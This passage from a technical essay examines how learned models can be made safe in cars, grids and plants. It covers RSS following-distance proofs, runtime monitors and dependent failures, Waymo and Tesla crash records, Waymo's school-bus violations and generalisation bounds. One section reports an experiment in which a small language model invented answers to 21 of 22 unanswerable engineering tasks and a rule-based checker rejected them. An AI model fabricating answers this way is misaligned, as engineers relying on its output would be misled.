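or zero if the result is negative. Here *v*ᵣ and *v*ₗ are the speeds of the follower and the leader, *ρ* is the follower's response time, and *a* is its greatest acceleration. The follower can always brake at *b*ᵣ or harder, and it assumes that the leader never brakes harder than *b*ₗ.

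The formula describes a bad case in which the leader brakes as hard as it can. The follower keeps accelerating for the whole response time, which accounts for the first two terms, and then brakes to a stop, which accounts for the third. The last term is the leader's stopping distance, which the follower can also use.

Suppose one car follows another, both at 25 metres a second (90 kilometres an hour). The follower takes 0.5 seconds to respond, during which it may accelerate at up to 0.3 g, and then brakes at 0.6 g or more. The leader brakes at 1 g or less. In the worst case, the follower travels 12.9 metres before braking and 59.5 metres while braking, and the leader travels 31.9 metres, so the minimum distance between them is 40.5 metres.

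When the distance falls below the minimum, the follower may use its full response time but must then brake at *b*ᵣ or harder until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. The formula guarantees that it stops in time. Every dangerous period starts from a safe distance, so this guarantee applies each time and the follower never hits the leader from behind. With several cars nearby, the follower calculates the permitted acceleration for each and does not exceed the lowest. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a proof of this part of RSS in a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof.

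Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) applies to any planner, learned or not. A learned planner can propose any acceleration, and a monitor reduces the proposal to the permitted value.

The guarantee is only that the car will not cause accidents. It can still be in one, because a car boxed in on a motorway cannot stop other cars from hitting it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also discuss a pedestrian who waits at a red light and then steps out too late for the car to stop. In their model, the car is not responsible and did not have to slow down beforehand. This may be a fair reading of the law, but a death counts towards the limit on tolerable risk whoever is at fault.

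### The numbers in the formula

The proof is only as good as the values for braking, and these change with the road. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, examined RSS in a study that Intel, Mobileye's parent company, funded and helped to write. They calculated the minimum distance for many combinations of braking. These four use the same speeds and response time as above:

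| Leader brakes at up to | Follower brakes at no less than | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 g | 0.6 g | 40.5 m |
| 1 g | 0.05 g (on ice) | 695 m |
| no limit | 0.6 g | 72.4 m |
| 0.5 g | 0.6 g | 8.8 m |

A car that always allowed for ice would keep almost 700 metres from the car in front, even on a dry summer day, but one that assumed dry roads would have no safety guarantee in winter. How hard the car in front can brake is also uncertain, since its owner may have fitted better brakes or tyres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that assuming it can brake harder makes the model sounder and the driving more defensive, and they want regulators to settle the values.

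Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the operating domain into many small regions, such as flat dry road or a hill with patches of ice. Engineers prove a safe following distance for the worst case in each region, and the car selects the region it is in. In freezing weather after rain, it would select a region with ice even if it had detected none. They acknowledge that this may seem only to move the uncertainty around, but argue that it separates what engineers can prove from what they can only estimate. The separation is useful, but most of the risk now comes from the estimate, because a car that selects "dry" on an icy road follows at 40 metres when it needs hundreds.

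That estimate may come from a learned model. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (2022) considers a learned estimate of the friction under the leader's tyres and finds that underestimating it is dangerous, because the follower then expects the leader to brake gently and comes too close. In the table, assuming that the leader can brake at only 0.5 g when it can brake at 1 g reduces the distance from 40.5 metres to 8.8. For the follower's own tyres, overestimating friction is the dangerous error, so engineers cannot make the system cautious by shifting all friction estimates in one direction.

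Koopman and colleagues also found collisions that the original formula misses. Suppose the follower drives at 30 metres a second and brakes at 1 g, while the leader drives at 20 and brakes at only 0.3 g. If the follower doesn't accelerate before braking, it needs 61 metres to stop and the leader needs 68, so the formula gives a minimum distance of zero. But the follower gains 15 metres on the leader before their speeds become equal, so if it starts less than 15 metres behind, it hits the leader while both are still moving. The original proof is correct under its assumption that the follower's guaranteed braking is weaker than the leader's hardest braking, but it would be a mistake to use the formula where that assumption fails. Koopman and colleagues supply a corrected version.

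### When the model and the monitor fail together

The numerical case for a monitor is simple. Suppose a learned model issues a dangerous command at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, or once in 10,000 hours, and the monitor misses one in 10,000 of these commands. Dangerous commands then get through at a rate of

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸ per hour,

which is the boundary between SIL 3 and SIL 4. Testing this directly at 95 percent confidence would take 300 million hours without a failure. Testing the parts separately takes 30,000 hours for the model and 30,000 dangerous commands for the monitor, and engineers can produce the commands on a test bench.

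The multiplication is correct only if the monitor misses one in 10,000 of the dangerous commands that the model actually issues. Suppose both rely on the same sensor, and the monitor misses one in 100 of them because the sensor is sometimes faulty. The result is then

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶ per hour,

a hundred times worse. A small overlap is enough to cause this. If the sensor fault lies behind only 1 percent of the model's dangerous commands and always blinds the monitor too, the monitor misses slightly more than one in 100, however well it handles the rest. Making it perfect on the other 99 percent would improve the result by only about 1 percent.

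Engineers call these dependent failures. Their causes include shared sensors, a shared power supply, fog, and a wrong threshold that the same team wrote into both components. The bench test would reveal none of these if testers gave the monitor correct sensor readings along with the commands. A backup with a high probability of perfection does not solve the problem either, because even perfect software gives the wrong answer when the sensor reading is wrong.

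*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that plain duplication is vulnerable to correlated faults and to design faults, both of which are common in learned components, and favours components that use different algorithms or different sensors. Mobileye's proposal for RSS relies on the same idea. Three sensing systems based on different technologies each judge whether a situation is dangerous, and the majority decides. If each system has a probability of at most *p* per hour of missing a danger, and the same limit for reporting a false one, the probability that the majority makes either mistake is at most

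6*cp*².

The factor *c* is 1 if the systems fail independently and larger if they tend to fail together. With *p* = 10⁻⁵ and *c* = 1, the bound is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, which meets Mobileye's target of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that about 10⁵ hours of data are enough, instead of 10⁹.

But to meet the target, *c* can then be no higher than about 1.7. If fog made two systems a hundred times more likely to fail together than they would by chance, the bound would be 6 × 10⁻⁸. Joint failures at the target rate are too rare to observe, so *c* cannot be measured directly, and the case for independence rests on engineering knowledge. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that radar works in bad weather but performs poorly around metal objects, while cameras have the opposite weakness. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, but they expect the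 camera to miss objects and the lidar to report ones that are not there. These are good reasons to expect some independence, but they do not establish that *c* is below 1.7.

### What the monitor has to perceive

A monitor can enforce a following distance only if the car ahead has been detected. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) observes that traditional monitors check a system's decisions but often rely on its perception without checking it. If a learned model misses a pedestrian, the planner and the monitor both receive data showing an empty road, and the command to continue passes every check. The National Academies committee raises the same problem for detectors that decide whether a car is still within its operating domain, which also make errors if they rely on learned vision.

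Some monitors don't need learned perception. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a factory robot that must not hit a person. A monitor compares the robot's braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle a laser detects, and stops the robot in time without identifying the obstacle. On a road, the same monitor would brake as hard for a moving car as for a pedestrian, which Ferreira and colleagues consider too conservative. Such monitors therefore suit slow machines in places where stopping is safe and causes little disruption.

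Another reply is to make the monitor allow for errors in perception. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes an extension of RSS in which perception supplies a set of possible worlds instead of a single one, and the monitor permits an action only if it is safe in all of them. Suppose the leader appears to be 50 metres ahead and travelling at 25 metres a second, but the distance could be wrong by 5 metres and the speed by 1 metre a second. In the worst case, the leader is 45 metres ahead and travelling at 24 metres a second. The minimum safe distance is then 43 metres, so the follower may continue. If the distance could be wrong by 10 metres, the leader might be only 40 metres ahead, and the follower would have to brake.

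This works well for measurement errors, but it helps with a missed pedestrian only if the set includes a world in which the pedestrian is there. The guarantee is also no stronger than the confidence that the set contains the true world, and the perception system usually supplies that confidence itself.

Engineers can also train the monitor. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an aircraft approaching a runway with vehicles on it. The monitor estimates from noisy observations how likely the aircraft is to come too close to them, and raises an alarm when that probability exceeds a threshold. Skurka and colleagues use physics to determine which movements are possible, and simulations to learn a range for the probability of each. The monitor assumes the worst values within these ranges. They prove that it never reports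 less risk than an ideal monitor with the same observations would, provided that the true probabilities lie within the learned ranges. In their experiments, it was safer and more accurate than monitors trained on the same data without such a model. But because the ranges are learned from data, somebody still has to justify the claim that they contain the true probabilities.

A text-only experiment shows that a checker can depend completely on its inputs. In *Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning*, İşcan (2026) had a small language model read engineering requirements and propose which quantity a sensor measures and with which sign. A reversed sign can make a control loop amplify errors instead of correcting them. A separate program released a proposal only if both the quantity and the sign followed from the text by fixed rules. For 21 of the 22 tasks that had no answer, the model invented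 one, and the program rejected all 21. None of the 83 plans the program released was wrong, which puts the error rate below about 3.5 percent at 95 percent confidence. In a later test, one of 146 releases was wrong.

The program could also ask a user for a missing fact. When İşcan supplied wrong answers, the program released the wrong plan in 169 of 431 cases, because it could check whether a conclusion followed from a fact but not whether the fact was true. The model contributed nothing to the correct plans, since the system released the same 83 plans when İşcan ran it without the model. A monitor strict enough to be trusted may therefore leave the learned model little to do.

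### Models simple enough to inspect

If the monitor does the critical work, engineers may ask whether they need an opaque model at all. Computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) that they often do not. Many developers train a model that nobody can understand and then use a second method to explain its predictions. Rudin objects that such an explanation cannot be completely faithful, because if it were, it would be identical to the model and people could use it directly. The explanation misleads people wherever it differs from the model. This happened with the Christchurch model, where a popular explanation method ranked groundwater as the least important factor in a prediction that was unphysical because of the groundwater.

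Rudin also says that readable models can be as accurate as complex ones, at least for tables of data in which each column means something. When many models fit such data about equally well, she argues, at least one is likely to be simple. In her best-known example, a model with three short rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend.

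The cases in the preceding sections mostly support her argument. The readable pneumonia model was more accurate than logistic regression, and the unconstrained additive model for Christchurch was only 2.4 points less accurate than XGBoost. But readability alone did not make either model safe, because both contained errors that somebody still had to find. The argument is also weaker for camera images, where a single pixel means nothing by itself and no short list of rules can find a pedestrian. Systems that need learned perception still need opaque models for that task, though they can use readable ones for the decisions that follow.

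The strictest version of this view leaves learned models out of the protective function. In the chemical plant, a pressure switch would shut down the process at 9 bar, and the classifier would only give the operators an earlier warning. The classifier's errors could waste their time or make them complacent, but could not prevent the shutdown.

### What standards and regulators accept

Current rules mostly favour a restricted role, although few of them forbid learned models outright. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 comes closest to forbidding them. It advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at SIL 2 and above, and it has no method for assigning a SIL to a trained network. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in 2024, adds guidance that divides AI technology into three classes: one that developers can assess under existing safety standards, one that needs additional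 methods, and one for which no adequate methods are known. A technical report contains no requirements, so nobody can certify a product against it.

The National Academies committee does not consider current learned components good enough for safety-critical use. It cites UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, as a good example of how to build a safety case, in which developers support every safety claim with evidence and argument. That evidence can include a monitor, a proof or a test record.

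ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles in December 2024. It extends the standards for electronic faults and for hazards that arise without any fault. Developers who follow it are also expected to provide a safety argument, including one about their training data. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is an interim document that ISO must later renew, turn into a full standard or withdraw.

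Aviation authorities are starting with the least autonomous uses. The 2024 guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) covers machine learning that assists people or works alongside them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. In November 2025 the agency opened a consultation on its first detailed rules. SAE and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, have been jointly drafting a development process for learned components, ARP6983/ED-324, which was still unfinished in 2025.

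The nuclear regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint principles for AI systems in September 2024. They recommend matching safeguards to the consequences of a failure and to the system's degree of autonomy, which favours models that only advise. The document does not authorise any particular use, and operators must still satisfy each country's existing rules.

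The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats many AI safety components as high-risk, including those that manage road traffic and supplies of water, gas and electricity. Their providers must manage risks, document the system, allow for human oversight and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Cars and aircraft remain under their own laws, which must take the Act's requirements into account. The Act sets no failure rate, but it names backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness.

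## The case for relying on data and operating experience

By the end of June 2026, cars run by the taxi service Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. This driving tested the whole system in real traffic, which no proof about a model can do. On the view that relies on data, developers should expand a model's use as this kind of record grows.

Supporters of this view also distrust hand-written knowledge. No team can write down everything a driver needs to know, and a crude rule can make a good model worse. The Christchurch models lost 10 to 13 points of accuracy when training forced them to follow the physics of shaking.

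### The argument from scale

The best-known statement of this argument is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). Sutton claims that in 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit more computation have beaten methods built on human knowledge by a large margin. In his account, researchers repeatedly build in what they know, which helps at first, but progress then levels off and a method based on search or learning overtakes theirs. He explains that computation keeps getting cheaper, and that built-in knowledge tends to complicate a program in ways that make the extra computation harder to use.

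Sutton's examples come from several fields. Most computer chess researchers tried to build human understanding of the game into their programs, but the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. The same happened in Go 20 years later, with programs that combined search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical models beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, learned networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

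These contests rewarded good average performance. A chess program that blunders in one game out of a hundred can still be the best in the world, and its blunders injure nobody. Researchers commonly measure the progress of general AI models by the tasks they can complete 50 or 80 percent of the time, but a protective function that worked on only 80 percent of demands would not even reach SIL 1.

The winning chess programs in Sutton's examples did not use human advice on how to play well, but they kept the rules of the game as a hard constraint on every move. Sutton also notes that modern vision networks still use convolution and certain invariances. His argument is therefore strong against writing a driving style by hand, but much weaker against a rule such as "do not pass a school bus while its stop arm is out", which resembles a rule of chess more than advice on strategy.

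### End-to-end driving and large fleets

Developers of end-to-end driving systems apply Sutton's lesson to cars. In a conventional design, one component detects objects, another predicts how they will move, and a third plans a path. Engineers decide what information passes between the components. An end-to-end system uses a single network, trained on recorded driving, to turn sensor data into a path or steering commands. Tesla is the best-known company to take this approach.

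The design avoids losing information between components. If a detector can report only cars, cyclists and pedestrians, the planner may receive no information about a mattress sliding off a truck. But unless the network produces some intermediate outputs, engineers lose a convenient place for a check, because there is no "red light" signal for a rule to use.

A large fleet can collect data on situations that designers did not foresee. Waymo (2026) equates 220 million miles with more than 250 human lifetimes of driving, or roughly 900,000 miles per lifetime. Most drivers would therefore never encounter a situation that arises once in 10 million miles. Waymo's fleet drove about 51 million miles between April and June 2026, so it would have encountered that situation about five times.

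Experience is less useful when the rare situations are all different. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of dangerous situation, each arising once in a billion miles. After 271 million miles, the fleet has about a 24 percent chance of having encountered any given kind, so it has probably never encountered about 760 of them. At four million miles a week, it would still encounter a new kind about three times a week. The model may handle many of these correctly because they resemble something it has seen, but no one can tell which ones from the mileage.

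Supporters also argue that waiting for proof leads to avoidable deaths. Waymo cites a RAND model in which introducing self-driving cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. The strength of this argument depends on how safe the alternative is, so it is strong for cars, which people would otherwise drive, but weak for the chemical plant, which could use a pressure switch instead.

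### Waymo's crashes and the human benchmark

Waymo compares its crash rate with that of human drivers in the same areas. Its crash data comes from the reports that driverless operators must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. The human rates come from police reports and estimates of the miles people drive. Waymo restricts them to passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. It counts every crash, regardless of who was at fault, and includes injuries to people outside its cars.

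| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction | 95% interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79 to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77 to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85 to 99% |

The percentages correspond to about 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 1,024, and about 3 serious crashes where they would have had 58. The intervals follow from these counts if crashes occur independently and the human rate is exact. Treating the human rate as exact has little effect on the intervals, because people drive billions of miles in these cities, so almost all the uncertainty comes from Waymo's smaller number of crashes.

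The choice of benchmark matters more. Waymo adjusts the human injury-crash rate upward because an estimated 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without this adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 74 percent lower. The comparison does not adjust for the time of day, and none of the cities gets much snow. The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it does not show that the cars are safer than a careful driver.

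An independent study, described by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), reached a similar result for injuries. The researchers counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, and found 64 in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. The rate of such crashes was 68 percent below the human rate, and the rate of injury crashes was 81 percent below it. The rate for all police-reportable crashes was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35 percent lower in San Francisco, but 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

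The evidence therefore supports the claim that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than today's drivers do on the same surface streets, but it does not yet allow a firm comparison of deaths. At the human rate used in the earlier calculation for self-driving cars, only about three fatal events would be expected in 271.3 million miles. Waymo does not publish a comparison of deaths because it considers its mileage still too small.

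The fleet is approaching the mileage needed for a comparison with human drivers. Even if none of its serious crashes was fatal, it would be just short of the 275 million miles that the failure-free formula requires. With one fatal crash, it would need about 435 million miles to show with 95 percent confidence that its fatality rate is below that of human drivers. At its recent pace, it would reach that distance in spring 2027.

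The cars' record of 271.3 million miles is far too short to show that they meet the aviation target of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. At an assumed average of 20 miles an hour, those miles took 13.6 million hours. Even if the cars had no catastrophic failures in that time, the record would support a rate of only about 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, some 200 times the target.

Waymo also pools the miles driven by many software versions, which gives it enough data for the comparison but does not show how safe the newest version is. Before releasing a version, the company decides whether it is safe enough using acceptance criteria and a safety case rather than the crash record, which it uses later to check the process.

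### Tesla's driverless service

Tesla has far less driverless mileage. According to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*, NHTSA's file on automated driving systems contains 43 crash reports from Tesla's robotaxis, up from 22 in July 2026. Most of the crashes were minor, and the median speed before the crash was 1 mile an hour. Tesla reported no injuries in 3.11 million driverless miles from January to mid-October. This total excludes miles driven with an employee in the car as a safety monitor.

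Tesla's record of zero injuries in 3.11 million miles supports an injury crash rate below about 0.96 per million miles at 95 percent confidence. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in Austin, where Tesla began its service, is 3.25 per million miles. The comparison favours Tesla, although its driverless cars mostly keep to slow streets in limited areas, and the benchmark reflects the streets that Waymo uses. The record shows almost nothing about serious injuries, because at the Austin benchmark of 0.17 serious injury crashes per million miles, human drivers would be expected to have only about 0.5 such crashes over the same distance.

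An earlier, much less favourable figure is also weak evidence. Grzelewski (2026), in *Elon Musk’s biggest bet hits a pothole*, reported an estimate of one crash per 57,000 miles, nearly four times the human rate, based on 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles. But driverless operators report scrapes that ordinary drivers do not. The IIHS researchers judged only 22 percent of the operators' crashes on public roads serious enough for a police report. If the same share applied to Tesla, it would have had about three such crashes, or one per 260,000 miles, against a US average of about one per 300,000 miles for each vehicle. Tesla's share may be higher, because NHTSA has since relaxed its reporting rule for minor incidents, but three crashes are too few to settle the question.

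NHTSA also has concerns about Tesla that crash counts do not resolve. It is reviewing how Tesla certified its Cybercab, a purpose-built robotaxi (Holt, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab is under federal investigation almost immediately after hitting the streets*). It is also examining a claim that Tesla's driverless taxis exceed speed limits near schools (Claims Journal, 2026, *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones*).

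### Designed rules inside Waymo's system

Waymo's record is the best evidence for relying on experience, but its system did not learn everything from data. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the regulator, NHTSA, describes a method for predicting what other road users will do and separate features that Waymo's engineers designed to keep the car out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The engineers could also change which consideration takes precedence.

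When a Waymo car encounters an ambiguous situation, it can send a question to a remote human assistant. Before each release, the company tests the vehicle's hardware, its driving behaviour and the service's operations.

Some of this checking may also depend on learning. *Waymo Safety Methodology*, a third-party summary, describes a framework Waymo announced in December 2025, in which one foundation model, a large general-purpose learned model, underlies three parts called the Driver, the Simulator and the Critic. If that description is right, an error in the shared model could affect both the driving and its evaluation, another case of dependent failures. The crash figures are for the whole combination, so they cannot show how much of the safety comes from learning, designed rules or people.

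### The stopped school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals, and to remain stopped. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly broke this law in Austin by stopping or slowing down for a bus and then driving on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

According to the recall filing, the fault came from an interaction between two parts of the software. The features for keeping out of the way of priority vehicles had existed for some time without causing this behaviour, but a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car moved on.

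The response was fast by the standards of car recalls:

- **Mid-September.** Waymo deployed the release widely. Its monitoring recorded the first known violation on 22 September.
- **October.** Engineers noticed that violations had increased and found the cause. NHTSA opened its own investigation on 17 October, after a media report about one of the cars.
- **5 to 17 November.** Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles. The new software no longer put getting out of the way ahead of remaining stopped for the bus.
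- **December.** Waymo filed the recall. It knew of 12 traffic citations related to the behaviour, and of no collisions.

Violations continued after the December recall, and the Austin school district had documented 23 illegal passes by late January (Education Week, 2026). In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the fix had worked. It found that most of the incidents under review happened after the update was completed in November 2025 (Reuters, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. That period includes the summer holidays, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it.

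At least one later violation had a different immediate cause. The US National Transportation Safety Board describes it in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up students. It then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus while it was stopped.

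Supporters of relying on experience can fairly say that operating the fleet exposed an interaction its designers had missed, and that Waymo updated every car before anybody was hurt. But the rule was already law, so nobody needed millions of miles of driving to learn it. The earlier software had not shown this fault, which also confirms that one version's record is weak evidence about the next.

A hard constraint against moving while the stop arm is out could have prevented the autumn violations wherever the car had recognised the signals. It would not have helped in January, because a person gave the system the wrong answer about whether the signals were active.

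The crash comparison includes none of these violations because none caused a crash. A system can therefore have an excellent injury record while repeatedly breaking a rule meant to protect children.

### From city streets to freeways

Waymo argues that success in its present cities builds confidence in its process for approving cars in new areas, but its experience on freeways is a reason for caution. In June 2026 the company recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles because the software had failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into an active construction zone on a freeway near San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic.

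California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November after incidents in construction zones. Waymo had already taken corrective actions after similar incidents in May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. After the ban, Waymo suspended freeway rides in all its markets (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The company said the construction zone encounters had caused no injuries or collisions.

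Waymo's published crash comparison covers only surface streets, so these freeway incidents do not contradict it. They show that a large reduction in crashes on one kind of road can be weak evidence about behaviour on another.

### What generalisation bounds promise

Statistical learning theory offers a more formal way to get from data to a guarantee. A generalisation bound is an upper limit on a model's error rate on new inputs, calculated from its performance on the training data. Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, give the typical form. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, every model that training could have produced satisfies

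true error ≤ error on the training data + *f*,

where *f* depends on the set of possible models, the training data and *δ*. They propose using such bounds in the risk calculation for a whole system, as engineers already use the failure rates of hardware.

The simplest case explains both the appeal and the difficulty. Suppose that training chooses among *M* possible models and finds one that makes no errors on *n* independent examples. A given model with a true error rate of *ε* gets through all the examples with a probability of about e^(−*εn*). The probability that any of the bad models gets through is at most *M* times as large. Setting this equal to *δ* gives

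*ε* = [ln *M* + ln(1/*δ*)] / *n*.

If the engineers fixed the model before they saw the examples, *M* is 1 and the formula is the same as for a failure-free test. The term ln *M* is the penalty for using the same data both to choose and to test the model.

For a small model with 1,000 parameters of 32 bits each, *M* is 2³²⁰⁰⁰ and ln *M* is about 22,000. After a million examples without an error, the bound on the error rate is 2.2 percent. Meeting the chemical plant's limit of 0.05 percent would take about 44 million such examples. For a model with a million parameters, a million examples give a bound of 2,200 percent, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100 percent.

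Real networks usually perform far better than such bounds suggest, so researchers have looked for tighter ones. Kaindl and Kramer reported in 2020 that a newer method based on compressing the network still gave bounds orders of magnitude above the measured error. They thought these bounds could already help engineers choose between models, but not yet certify one.

A tighter formula would still depend on the main assumption, that future inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. Suppose a model is wrong on every image of a construction zone, and one training image in 100,000 shows such a zone. These errors add 0.001 percentage points to its error rate. On a road where one image in 100 shows a construction zone, they add one percentage point. The bound holds only for the original mix of images.

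Collecting more examples of rare cases can create a similar mismatch. Kaindl and Kramer recommend adding difficult examples when a bound is too weak, but acknowledge that this may make the training data differ from the inputs the model will receive in service. They suggest limiting each model to an "applicability domain" in which it has shown acceptable error rates, and having it withhold its output elsewhere. A Californian highway and an old Italian city might need different models, and another layer of software would have to identify which one applies. The guarantee would then depend on that layer detecting when the car has left the conditions covered by the model's data.

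## Does added knowledge remove the failures that matter?

A guarantee based on data no longer holds when a model is used outside the conditions its data cover. Domain knowledge should help most in those conditions. If so, models with added knowledge should make fewer serious errors there than similar models without it. Electricity grids provide some of the clearest tests, because engineers know the equations and can calculate how badly a small neural network could violate them.

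### Three models of one generator

Kang, Kim and Yun (2026), in *Knowledge Integration in Differentiable Models*, compared three ways to model a generator connected to a large grid. The generator's rotor moves like a weight on a spring with some friction. Its angle *δ* obeys

*M* d²*δ*/d*t*² + *D* d*δ*/d*t* + *K* sin *δ* = *P*,

where *M* is the inertia, *D* the damping, *K* the strength of the grid's pull and *P* the mechanical power that drives the rotor.

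- **Data-driven.** A neural network learns from recorded motion how fast the angle and the speed change in each state. Nobody gives it the equation.
- **Soft constraint.** A physics-informed network takes a time and returns the angle and speed. Training penalises it for breaking the equation.
- **Hard constraint.** A program simulates the equation itself and learns only the values of *M* and *D*.

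For the first test, the researchers trained the data-driven and soft-constrained models on 10 seconds of simulated motion and used them to predict 20 seconds. These are the average relative errors over ten runs:

| Motion | Quantity | Data-driven | Soft constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Angle | 0.5% | 2.1% |
| Stable | Speed | 2.0% | 13% |
| Oscillating | Angle | 4.3% | 27% |
| Oscillating | Speed | 12% | 120% |

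The data-driven model, which used no physics, did better in every comparison, but the comparisons were uneven. The soft-constrained model's training gave zero weight to the recorded motion, so it learned only from the equation and the starting state. It was also not trained on times beyond 10 seconds, whereas the data-driven model takes the current state as its input and mostly received states like those in its training data. The penalty for violating the equation needs no measurements, so in principle the researchers could have applied it up to 20 seconds. The result therefore depends more on what each network represents than on the value of knowing the equation.

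The second test was to estimate *M* and *D* from the oscillating motion, this time with the soft-constrained model also fitting the data.

| Noise in the data | Error in *M*, soft | Error in *M*, hard | Error in *D*, soft | Error in *D*, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17% | 0.002% | 1.3% | 0.9% |
| 5% | 0.33% | 0.16% | 2.4% | 23% |

The hard constraint gave a better estimate of inertia than the soft constraint at every noise level, but a much worse estimate of damping when the data were noisy. Damping has little effect on the motion, so noise easily obscures that effect. Kang and colleagues suspect that the soft-constrained network absorbs some of the noise by letting its curve deviate slightly from the equation. The hard-constrained model can only change *M* and *D*, so the noise has to distort one of those estimates.

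The error in damping did little harm. With a controller designed from one set of the noisy estimates, the generator's path differed from its path with the true values by 0.3 percent in angle and 2.8 percent in speed. However, all the data came from simulating the same equation that the hard-constrained model contains, so the study shows the benefit of correct knowledge but does not test an equation that is slightly wrong.

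### Worst cases in power-flow networks

Grid operators regularly solve the optimal power flow problem, which means choosing each generator's output to meet demand at the lowest cost without exceeding the limits of any generator or line. A neural network can predict the answer much faster than a conventional solver can calculate it, but the prediction may break those limits.

In *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020) calculated how badly neural networks could violate constraints in a simplified version of the problem, called DC optimal power flow. They used seven test grids with 9 to 300 buses (connection points). For each grid, they generated 100,000 demand patterns, with every load between 60 and 100 percent of its maximum, and trained networks on the correct answers to 80 percent of them. The training included no physics. They then translated each trained network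 into equations with a yes-or-no variable for each ReLU, and used a solver to search the whole demand range for the pattern that caused the largest constraint violation.

The true worst violation was on average 6.7 times as large as the worst one among the 100,000 demand patterns. On the 118-bus grid, the worst line overload in the data was 16 megawatts, while the true worst was 511 megawatts. The worst violation of a generator's limits on that grid was 998 megawatts, almost a quarter of the grid's maximum demand. On the 57-bus grid, the solver proved that no demand pattern in the range would overload a line.

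Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (2021), in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow*, made the same calculation for networks trained with and without physics. Their fullest penalty uses the KKT conditions, a set of equations and limits that only the cheapest permitted solution satisfies. They applied it to the training examples and to 50,000 other demand patterns whose solutions they had not calculated.

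| Grid | Worst generator violation, without physics | With physics | Worst line overload, without physics | With physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 buses | 365 MW | 133 MW | 146 MW | 54 MW |
| 118 buses | 572 MW | 209 MW | 252 MW | 95 MW |
| 162 buses | 1,725 MW | 696 MW | 1,224 MW | 475 MW |

The penalty reduced all six worst cases by 60 to 64 percent, but none of them to zero. On the largest grid, the remaining violation of 696 megawatts is about a tenth of maximum demand. The true improvement may be smaller, because the researchers tried several weights for the penalty and kept those with the lowest worst generator violation. Other choices also affect the worst case. On the 118-bus grid, the networks that Venzke and colleagues trained without physics were larger and had more training examples, but their worst generator violation was 998 megawatts, compared with 572 here.

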